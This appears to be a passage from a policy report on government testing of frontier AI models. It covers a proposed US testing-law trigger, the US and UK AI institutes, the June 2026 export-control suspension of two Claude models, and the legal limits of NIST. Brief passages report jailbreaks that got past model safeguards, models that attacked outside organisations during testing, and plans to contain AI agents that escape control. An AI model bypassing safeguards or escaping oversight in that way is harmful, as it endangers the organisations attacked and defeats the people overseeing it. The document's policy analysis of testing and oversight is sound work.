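The carmakers' case looks quick at first only because the Commission started work on a law before the deadline. Europe waited 17 years from 1998 for a fully binding limit. Australia went from a refusal to a working rule in less than two years, but AI developers might release several generations of models in that time. A regulator could avoid most of the delay by writing the replacement rules before anyone fails to meet the voluntary ones.

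The legislatures of Australia and the EU had also already settled the hardest political question by deciding that binding rules would apply. In the United States, Congress would have to pass the backstop first. That may be a little easier than passing an immediate mandate, because companies that expect to cooperate can assume it will never affect them. But opponents who already suspect that voluntary testing will become mandatory would see a backstop as proof, with some justification.

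### A trigger for a US testing law

The quality of frontier models is much harder to measure than exhaust gas, so a US backstop would do better to measure whether developers cooperate. Congress could build one on the 30-day access period in the June 2026 executive order. A short version might have these terms:

1. **Target:** At least 30 days before anyone outside the company can use a covered frontier model, the developer gives the US institute full access. This means the final model, a version with reduced safety guardrails, and whatever else the institute needs to run a list of tests it has already published.
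2. **Deadline:** Every six months, the director of NIST publishes a certificate listing each covered model that companies released and the date on which the institute got full access to it.
3. **Judge:** The Commerce Department's inspector general, who did not negotiate the arrangement, checks the certificate against the institute's records.
4. **Consequence:** If the certificate shows a release without 30 days of full access, or if no certificate appears on time, every developer of covered models has a legal duty to submit them for testing, starting 60 days later. The duty and the penalties are already in the statute.

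This would require testing but not a passing result. The third and fourth terms address the Commission's reluctance to admit that the carmakers were failing. An administration that wanted to protect the industry could not block the mandate by staying silent. It would have to publish a false certificate, which is riskier. Writing the duty into the statute would also avoid a delay like the year Australia spent drafting standards. The US Supreme Court has long accepted laws that take effect when an official finds a certain fact, notably in *Field v. Clark* (1892), a tariff case.

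A company could still game this trigger, probably without ever refusing access outright. It could deliver the ordinary model on time, then spend three weeks negotiating over confidentiality before handing over the version with reduced guardrails. Counting the 30 days from full access helps, but the parties could argue about what "full" means, and an institute that depends on the company's goodwill might let the matter go. The company could also call a powerful new model an update to an old one, or avoid the trigger completely by using the model only internally for months. The models that attacked outside organizations in the summer of 2026 did so during testing, and the EU is now arguing about this same gap in covering internal use.

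If the duty instead began whenever the institute failed to finish its tests before a model's release, the company and any official who wanted to avoid a mandate would both prefer short, shallow tests that always finished on time. And if the institute missed a date because Congress had cut its budget, the law would impose a duty that the institute lacked the means to carry out.

Because the duty would fall on the whole industry, companies that cooperate would have a reason to pressure one that doesn't. But a rich company might deliberately trigger the duty if it thought compulsory testing would hurt smaller competitors more.

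The most serious flaw in this draft is the delay. A developer could cooperate for years, release its most dangerous model without testing, and have up to eight months before the duty took effect. Congress could close most of that gap by imposing the duty on the offending company at once and applying it to the model already on sale. The six-month certificate would then determine only whether the duty extended to other companies.

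## The US and UK AI institutes: what voluntary testing has built

A trigger like this would give most of the work to the US institute. Its ability to do that work depends on the first three steps of the incremental argument: gaining staff and access, developing tests, and earning trust. It has had three years to take those steps. UK AISI is a useful comparison because it started at almost the same time, also on voluntary terms, but with more money and steadier political support.

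### From the founding to the Chinese assessments

Both governments announced their institutes around Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The US Commerce Department created the American institute by its own decision, without a statute. Under President Biden, leading companies promised to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to the Associated Press.

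In April 2024 the two governments agreed to develop tests together. That August the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year the two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published results on each model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development. Getting from an announcement to published tests of two leading models took about thirteen months, which is fast for a new government office.

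Biden also used an executive order, in October 2023, to impose a narrower but mandatory requirement: developers of the largest models had to report the results of their own safety tests. The order relied on a Cold War law on industrial production. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The voluntary institute continued after mandatory reporting ended, so a requirement that rests only on a president's order may be no more durable than a voluntary program, and may even be less durable because opponents have something specific to revoke.

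In February 2025, reports of coming layoffs put the US institute's survival in doubt. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that with the cuts the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. In June the administration kept the institute but removed "safety" from its name. Carson, whose group wants mandatory testing, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

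He was right about the testing, but the mission did change. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST's current mission page, lists voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations that concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute must also look for backdoors in rival countries' systems and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. That last task is odd for an institute whose own tests Congress might someday make mandatory, since it would by then have spent years arguing against other governments' requirements.

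After the renaming, much of CAISI's public work concerned Chinese models. It published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. In November, it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though behind the leading American ones. It published a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the institute needs no permission to test them, just as NHTSA needs none to crash a car it has bought. Assessing Chinese models gave the institute's staff practice and brought their work public attention, but it is poor evidence that American developers would keep cooperating with a tester that embarrassed them. The institute had finished 40 or more assessments by May 2026, but the public has seen only a handful.

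### The US institute in 2026

The trouble over leadership began in April with Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. According to most accounts, the White House removed him as director after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's account, that Burns was still going through the hiring process when the department chose Chris Fall instead. The Washington Post, as cited by MeriTalk, reported that the White House acted when it realized Burns had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was on bad terms. His time there was no secret, so on either account the White House and the department were not coordinating. The episode may discourage other researchers with experience at a frontier company, the people the institute most needs, from joining.

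In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Transformer reports that later that month the department took down the section of its website that described them, without explanation. The removal makes it harder for outsiders to check what the companies promised, though it doesn't cancel the agreements. Being able to check matters because public embarrassment is one of the few penalties for breaking a voluntary agreement.

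The June executive order assigned the new classified benchmark to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work the institute was already doing.

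The pause had two exceptions, both for Chinese models. On July 17, CAISI (2026) released an assessment of Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. It had finished the work 22 days after the model came out, on July 8, so a full assessment can apparently fit within the 30 days envisaged in the June order. The same month, the institute tested Moonshot's newest model with its UK counterpart and published the results as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In late November, the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the latest news on CAISI's own page.

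Even the institute's reports on Chinese models had become narrower. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, complained in August that the institute no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in those models, although the administration, in its own AI Action Plan, had told it to study them.

Fall left in July after three months. Press reports said he resigned, though Khanna's letter also cites reporting that the White House forced him out. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head while keeping his existing job.

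By October the institute had its third name, in which "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, replaces "AI". That month the administration planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, according to the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the institute. If so, the informal reporting line that came to light in November mostly revealed influence the White House had held since spring, including when it halted publication.

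None of this seems to have stopped the testing. Two sources told Transformer in the summer that the institute was testing frontier models as before, but outsiders could no longer see most of the results.

Members of both parties objected. In June the Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible" (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). He cited its findings on security flaws in DeepSeek's models, and Khanna cited the joint test of Kimi K3. Some legislators had therefore begun to rely on the institute's work, as the third step of the incremental argument requires. But the bad results they relied on hurt no American company. It is much less clear that they would defend a report that stopped OpenAI or Google from launching a product.

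### What more money buys

The US institute's 2026 budget is reported as either about $15 million or $10 million, depending on whether a loan is counted. Congress appropriated $10 million for the institute, out of $55 million for NIST's work on AI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations. The institute also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to the government's computer systems. Transformer spreads the loan over two years and so reports about $15 million for 2026, while the Associated Press counts only the appropriation. The lower figure better indicates how many permanent staff the institute can hire, because the loan will run out.

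The same difference explains why the press gives two figures for the gap with Britain. The Associated Press puts the US budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer says that UK AISI has almost six times as much as the US institute, or a little under $90 million. Both estimates are close to the $84 million that the Institute for Progress wants for the US institute, which would roughly match what Britain already spends.

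| | US institute | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Money per year | About $15 million, of which $10 million is appropriated | Roughly $80–90 million |
| Staff | Small | More than three times as many |
| Basis of access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Flaws credited to it in 2026 documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable | None | Several |
| Public reports | Apparently no new model assessments since July 2026 | Regular |
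| Power to compel a developer | None | None |

UK AISI has almost six times the money and a little over three times the staff of its US counterpart, so it can spend nearly twice as much per employee. It can put the extra money toward higher salaries or more computing power, both of which evaluators need in large amounts.

Its published output is correspondingly large. In December 2025 it released the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on two years of testing. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement by Britain's technology department (DSIT), the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. In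 July 2026 AISI published new results on the hacking abilities of open-weight models, while its American partner was under orders to say less.

The developers' own documents show a similar pattern. Companies usually release a model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and the related model Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the US institute, according to Transformer. This is a rough measure, because companies choose which findings to credit and the US institute may have reported some privately. The US institute has also found flaws in earlier work. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had discovered two new security holes in ChatGPT Agent, which the company quickly fixed. Still, selective crediting and private reporting probably don't fully explain the difference in two such important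 releases.

UK AISI also has more influence within its government than the US institute has. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI, and its interim director had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency. It works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, and ministers have asked both to help develop ways of containing AI agents that escape control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The US institute played only a minor part in the administration's decisions that summer about which frontier models could be on the market.

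Funding and political standing probably explain much of the difference between the two institutes, but two cases are too few to separate their effects. Both may well have the same cause, since a government that values its testers will fund them and listen to them. The British institute can also speak plainly more easily because Britain has no large frontier developer apart from Google's London-based DeepMind, so a bad test result rarely threatens a British company.

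That position also has a drawback. In September 2026, press reports claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until a US review was complete. UK AISI wrote in a letter that Anthropic had made clear no organization outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On October 12 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not give a full list of models, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and ministers have never confirmed a wider loss of access. But Narayan conceded that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

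UK AISI had done almost everything that advocates of the incremental approach expect of a voluntary tester, yet its access still depended on a foreign government. No foreign government stands between American developers and the US institute, but the White House could tell the institute to stop testing.

### The law Britain promised

Britain came closer than any other government to promising in advance that voluntary testing would become mandatory. The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto pledged "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. After Labour won by a landslide, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative program, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute more independent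 of ministers.

The bill never appeared. It had also made no progress under Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. The government published an update on its AI work on September 7, 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had attacked real companies, but the update did not list a frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for such a bill.

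Labour MP Alex Sobel went further in September, introducing a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). The bill defines the banned systems as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can get around or neutralize human authorities. Bills of this kind rarely become law without the government's support, which Sobel's lacked.

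In his October speech Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The government planned to amend a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords, possibly to require reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI policy, said the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that even the reporting duty might fall only on the operators of essential services that an AI system attacks, and not on the company that built the system.

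A likely reason for this is American politics. It can't be a lack of testing capacity, since UK AISI was probably the best-prepared government tester in the world. British press reports in 2025 said ministers were holding the bill back partly to stay in step with the Trump administration. The dispute over access in September 2026 gave them another reason for caution, because a new legal duty on American developers might have endangered the voluntary arrangement. A voluntary tester's dependence on goodwill can therefore become an argument against a mandate, even if all its staff want one.

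There is less evidence of ordinary crowding out. Narayan said that the government would not "look to law alone" and would also rely on British expertise and institutions. Ministers tend to say this when they would rather not legislate, but it is much weaker evidence than NHTSA's formal refusal of a braking rule in 2017. It would be fairer to say that UK AISI gave the government something respectable to point to while it delayed legislation for other reasons.

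Three years is a short time compared with the older cases, such as the steamboat inspectors, who waited fourteen years for a real test to apply. But the EU passed its AI Act in 2024, before its AI Office had much testing experience, while Britain built an excellent tester and still has no law. This suggests that skilled testers would improve a British mandate but have done little to bring one about.

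### What would survive a hostile administration

The US institute's experience since 2025 gives some idea of which of its assets would last under a government that wanted it gone.

Staff are the easiest to lose. Some have already left the institute, and specialists who can earn several times as much in industry need little encouragement to leave. A team that has learned to test frontier models together takes years to replace, though some former staff could bring their knowledge back under a later administration or take it to another agency.

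Test suites survive better, at least as files. Because of the joint work with Britain, people outside the US government also understand many of the methods, so closing the American institute would not erase them. But the tests still become outdated. A hacking test that was hard for models in 2024 is a poor measure of models in 2026, and a suite that nobody updates for a presidential term would be useful mostly as a template.

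The US institute's access to companies' models has lasted through a change of president. Anthropic and OpenAI kept working with it, and three more developers joined in 2026. OpenAI publicly called for the institute to be strengthened the week before the White House curbed it. Companies have reason to keep taking part under either party because they gain technical help and some political cover. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have been promoting private evaluation firms as an alternative. The companies can limit these firms' access and drop their services. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked the Associated Press what role that leaves for government testing.

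Trust would probably take the longest to rebuild. The events of 2026 pushed the institute toward a position where companies trust it with their secrets but the public cannot judge its work. A new director could resume publication in a week, but readers would still wonder what the White House had withheld in the meantime.

Codification would protect some of this by keeping a president from abolishing the institute by order and by making its main functions harder to reassign. Transformer argues that the stability might also attract more talent. MeriTalk reports that Jay Obernolte, who favors codification, said at a hearing in early 2026 that it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency.

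But a statute that only established the institute would have prevented almost none of what happened to it in 2026. The White House could still have removed a director, taken down web pages, stopped the reports and asked staff to answer informally to someone else. Congress would also have to appropriate the money every year, whatever sum the statute authorized.

CISA shows that a statute gives an agency only limited protection. Congress established CISA in 2018, but since Trump's return it has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute. By mid-2026 it had gone the whole term without a Senate-confirmed director. CISA can do much less for now, but it still exists, and a later president could rebuild it faster than a new agency could start from nothing.

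Writing the institute into law could also lock in the wrong mission. At the hearing with Obernolte, Kratsios supported making the institute permanent but wanted it to concentrate on technical standards, which he called "what NIST is really good at". A permanent institute with a mandate mainly to write standards could be worse at testing frontier models than the current one, which lacks a secure legal basis.

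A duty to publish would have made more difference than permanence. If the law had required the institute to release a summary of each assessment within, say, 60 days, the June instruction would have been illegal, and Congress would not have needed to send letters asking what had happened. Such a law would need an exception for details that could help an attacker, which an administration could stretch. An administration could also avoid the duty by giving the most sensitive tests to the NSA, as the June order had already begun to do.

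## The June 2026 suspension of two Claude models: why the institute cannot compel

The US institute can warn a developer or the White House that a model is dangerous, but it cannot keep the model off the market. When the government forced two Claude models off the market for eighteen days in June 2026, it acted through a different part of the Commerce Department and used an export control law. Ten days earlier, President Trump had issued an order on voluntary testing, which stated that it did not authorize licensing of AI models.

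### The letter and its withdrawal

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of organizations that protect computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026). The letter required the company to get a license before any foreign national could use either model, including people in the United States on temporary visas and its own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

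The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, said that the flaw was serious and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) replied that several weaker models, some from competitors, could find the same software vulnerabilities. If so, the bypass gave attackers little they didn't already have, but Anthropic ran that comparison itself.

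Commerce eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let a list of approved organizations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, a date that the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) confirms. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own count, stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. After the controls ended, the company kept consulting the government about which other partners could have Mythos 5.

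### What the institute's tests contributed

It is unclear whether the institute tested anything before the letter went out. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce office that runs export controls. He told a House hearing in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged to the US institute, but he did not describe any test.

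There is better evidence that the institute helped to end the suspension. Anthropic wrote on June 30 that the institute's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Tom's Hardware reported that the institute reviewed the safeguards before Commerce lifted the controls, though it may have relied on the same post. The tests very probably took place, since Anthropic would have taken a foolish risk by inventing tests by the department that had just shut down its models. The praise deserves less weight, because the institute was under orders at the time not to publish its assessments and the account of its verdict comes from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

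The praise for the old safeguards is also hard to reconcile with the letter. Either Commerce overrode its own testers, who already thought the safeguards strong on June 12, or it acted before they had finished testing. The suspension is therefore a poor example of a government test leading to a government decision. The lifting of the suspension is a better example, since the secretary wrote in his letter of June 26 that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

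### NIST can measure but cannot order

The letter cited two provisions, neither of which gives NIST any role. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that a regulation normally requires. Commerce had used such letters before to stop sales of advanced chips to China. A willful violation of the export-control act can bring a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison, which helps explain why Anthropic obeyed within hours.

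NIST's own statutes give it much weaker powers. They let it do research, develop measurement methods and work with industry on voluntary standards. In 2020 Congress told it to do the same for AI and to write what the law expressly calls a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. A technology-transfer law from the 1980s lets federal laboratories sign cooperative research agreements with companies and keep commercially valuable results confidential for up to five years. These powers are enough for NIST to sign a testing agreement with a willing developer. Some of NIST's computer-security standards are compulsory, but only for federal agencies.

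Congress has already given NIST powers of compulsion for investigating building failures. It passed the National Construction Safety Team Act in 2002, after the collapse of the World Trade Center. When a building failure kills many people, NIST's investigators can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena evidence, but they cannot make anyone adopt their recommendations. Such powers are therefore compatible with NIST's character as a scientific body. An equivalent law for AI would give the institute a right of access without making it a licensing agency.

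Until Congress passes such a law, the institute's expertise gives it no legal authority. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that federal regulators could not make states follow federal accounting rules when setting local telephone rates. The Court wrote that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it that power.

Two later rulings make it riskier for an agency to read new powers into an old statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had relied on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation away from coal. The Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political significance needs "clear congressional authorization". A claim that NIST's authority over measurement lets it hold back every new frontier model would almost certainly not meet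 that standard. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute and to decide for themselves what the words mean. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, for example to update a list of tests as models change.

### Where else the government could find compulsion

| Source | What it can compel | From whom | How it can end |
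|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, as used in 2023 | Reports, including the developer's own test results | Developers above a computing threshold | A new president can revoke the order, as Trump did |
| Purchasing conditions | Tests or other terms as the price of a sale | Companies that want federal business | Agencies can rewrite the terms; suppliers can sue if the government punishes them |
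| Export controls | A license before foreigners get access | Anyone exporting a controlled item | Commerce can withdraw them; companies can dispute that access is an export |
| June 2026 order | Nothing | Developers that opt in | The president can revoke it; a developer can stop taking part |

The initial threshold in President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their safety-test results, their training runs, who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected them. The order did not require developers to submit a model to government testers. The Defense Production Act punishes willful refusal to supply information with a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison.

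A future president could revive that duty and might try to extend it to testing. The 2023 order justified the reports as a way to ensure the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". That wording ties safety to a law about keeping the military supplied. It may support a demand for information, but a court applying *West Virginia* would probably want clearer authority from Congress before it let the government test every large model. The order also used emergency economic powers to propose that American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Those powers are meant for foreign threats, so they offer little basis for testing an American developer's model before Americans use it.

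Purchasing conditions are legally safer but, like the car specifications of 1964, they don't bind a company that can do without federal sales. Anthropic's defense contract was worth up to $200 million, while its annualized revenue in May 2026 was more than $47 billion. A rich developer could give up government business rather than accept a test it disliked, though a smaller one might not.

The administration's dispute with Anthropic shows the legal limits of the government's purchasing power. The company had asked the Defense Department not to use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the department declared it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with it. In August, according to the Congressional Research Service, a federal judge in California struck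 down one designation and the instruction to contractors, finding that they violated the company's constitutional rights. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, which lets the department remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. The rulings rest on different statutes, but together they suggest that the government has much more freedom to choose its suppliers than to punish them in the rest of the market.

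The June order compels nothing. An early unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later draft gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because companies could run the review alongside their other release preparations, as quoted in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that the framework was for models that represent a real jump in hacking ability, not for every new version.

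The order is also narrower than the debate about it suggests, because the NSA's classified benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that was very good at helping someone make a biological weapon but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Ropes & Gray notes that because the criteria are secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model will meet them. The order also lets officials help choose the "trusted partners" who receive a model early. A Cato Institute analyst warned that this could allow retaliation against companies in conflict with the administration.

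The clause in the White House text disclaiming any licensing power applies only to the section on frontier models. A later section preserves whatever authority the law already gives executive departments. Commerce could therefore impose a license requirement ten days later without technically contradicting the president. Anthropic could hardly have avoided the requirement by volunteering under the new framework, because officials had until August to design that framework.

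At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's pathway. Developers can still legally decline a test, but they now risk a letter like the one Anthropic received. The threat may already have influenced another developer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on June 26 the developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and had shared the partners' names with officials.

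### Is using a model an export?

The strength of that threat depends partly on whether Commerce's legal theory is sound. Export rules cover intangible "technology" as well as goods. They also treat releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A model's weights fit this rule fairly well, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and an ordinary user only sends questions and receives answers.

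Commerce could argue that the models' answers are themselves technology. The rules define the term to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, so an answer that helped someone build a controlled hacking tool might count. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted the models as a whole without identifying which controlled items their answers would help produce.

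Another argument relies on distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Access to a model might therefore give away part of its technology, and Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of copying its models this way. But BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The rules also exclude a program's machine-readable form from deemed exports, even though skilled engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. It would be odd to treat the possibility of copying as a release for AI models but not for ordinary software.

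BIS took the opposite position in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it found that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Companies have relied on those opinions since. Mayer Brown also points to the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 to give BIS authority over remote access. The bill is weaker evidence because legislators sometimes vote to confirm a power an agency already has.

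Even if access is an export, the letter may have been too broad. Section 744.22 concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls that breadth unprecedented. Four House members, two from each party, asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process in section 4817 (letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later said that Commerce letters of this kind did not need the interagency review that license applications get, but that doesn't settle what section 4817 requires.

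Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to Commerce than most of these critics and finds its authority "facially plausible". But he thinks a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which the two sides disputed. The critics seem to have the better reading of the rules on remote access, and after *Loper Bright* Commerce cannot count on courts to defer to its interpretation. But judges are wary of second-guessing national-security decisions, and Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A challenger would have to show that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

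Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded the export-control act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It dropped the case once Anthropic's models were available abroad again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No court ruled on whether the government had exceeded the act, so Commerce can threaten to use it the same way again. Even an unlawful threat can be effective, because a company may lose less by complying than by spending months in court with its main product switched off.

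### What a statute would have to supply

The suspension could make a testing law either more or less likely. Anthropic now says that rules on government access and testing "should be codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to all frontier developers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a power to block dangerous releases several days before the letter, so the letter did not create that position. But officials who can already stop a release by letter have less reason to want a statute that would limit them, so such letters can take the place of a law, just as a voluntary program can. Kessler told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

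The House members' letter asked Commerce twelve questions about its standards, evidence and procedure. Many of them concern matters that a testing statute would settle in advance. It would need at least six parts:

1. A duty of access. The law has to say what a developer hands over and when. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ran on the same model, so a test of that model alone would have missed the safeguards that the dispute was about. The duty should cover both.

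2. Covered developers. A company can calculate before training whether it will exceed a computing threshold like the one in the 2023 order, but an efficient model might be dangerous and still fall below it. The NSA's benchmark measures hacking ability directly but keeps developers guessing. Congress could use a public computing threshold to decide who must submit a model, and let regulators add smaller models that tests show to be dangerous.

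3. A test or standard. A duty to be tested needs only a tester and a procedure, whereas a duty to pass needs a definition of failure. The industry has not agreed on how to judge the severity of a safeguard bypass. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much ability the user gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the bypass helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. The first measure would have helped Anthropic's case in June, so a regulator should check such a scale before adopting it.

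4. A decision-maker. The House members had to ask who could restore access to the models. Congress could let the institute test and leave the decision to another office, which might make developers more willing to share information with the testers. The drawback is that the other office could ignore the results. A requirement to give written reasons that address the institute's findings would reduce that risk.

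5. Penalties. The Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine means nothing to a company with billions in revenue. Refusing access and releasing a model against an order are different offenses, and the second needs a power to halt the release as well as a fine.

6. Judicial review. Legion sued eleven days after the letter, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so an ordinary lawsuit was too slow to be of much use. A statute could set short deadlines and let a judge examine classified test results in private. It should also say whether the model stays off the market while the case continues. If it does, a mistaken order costs the developer and its customers weeks of use. If it doesn't, the public bears the risk that the testers were right.

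## Whether AI evaluations are precise enough for a legal requirement

A law that requires developers to pass a test has to define failure precisely enough to survive a lawsuit. NHTSA learned this in 1972, after carmakers challenged a rule meant to protect people who did not fasten their seat belts.

### A crash-test dummy fails in court

The rule required "passive" protection, which works without any action by the occupant. In practice, this meant airbags. To check compliance, testers would crash cars with dummies inside, for example into a barrier at 30 miles per hour, and compare the forces on the dummies with set limits. Chrysler, Ford and other manufacturers argued that airbags were not ready and that the test dummies gave inconsistent results.

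In *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court rejected the argument about airbags. It held that NHTSA could require technology that carmakers had not yet perfected, because Congress had wanted to push the industry. But the 1966 act also required standards to be stated in "objective terms". Judge John Peck took this to mean that a test must give identical results under identical conditions and follow a rational procedure, and that compliance must depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion.

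The crash-test dummy was not specified precisely enough for a legal requirement. NHTSA had borrowed the specification from an engineering society, which had written it in general terms for a research tool. The neck could have any stiffness, which affected the forces measured at the head. The chest and head could vary too. Two laboratories could each build a dummy that met the specification, crash the same model of car and disagree about whether the car was legal.

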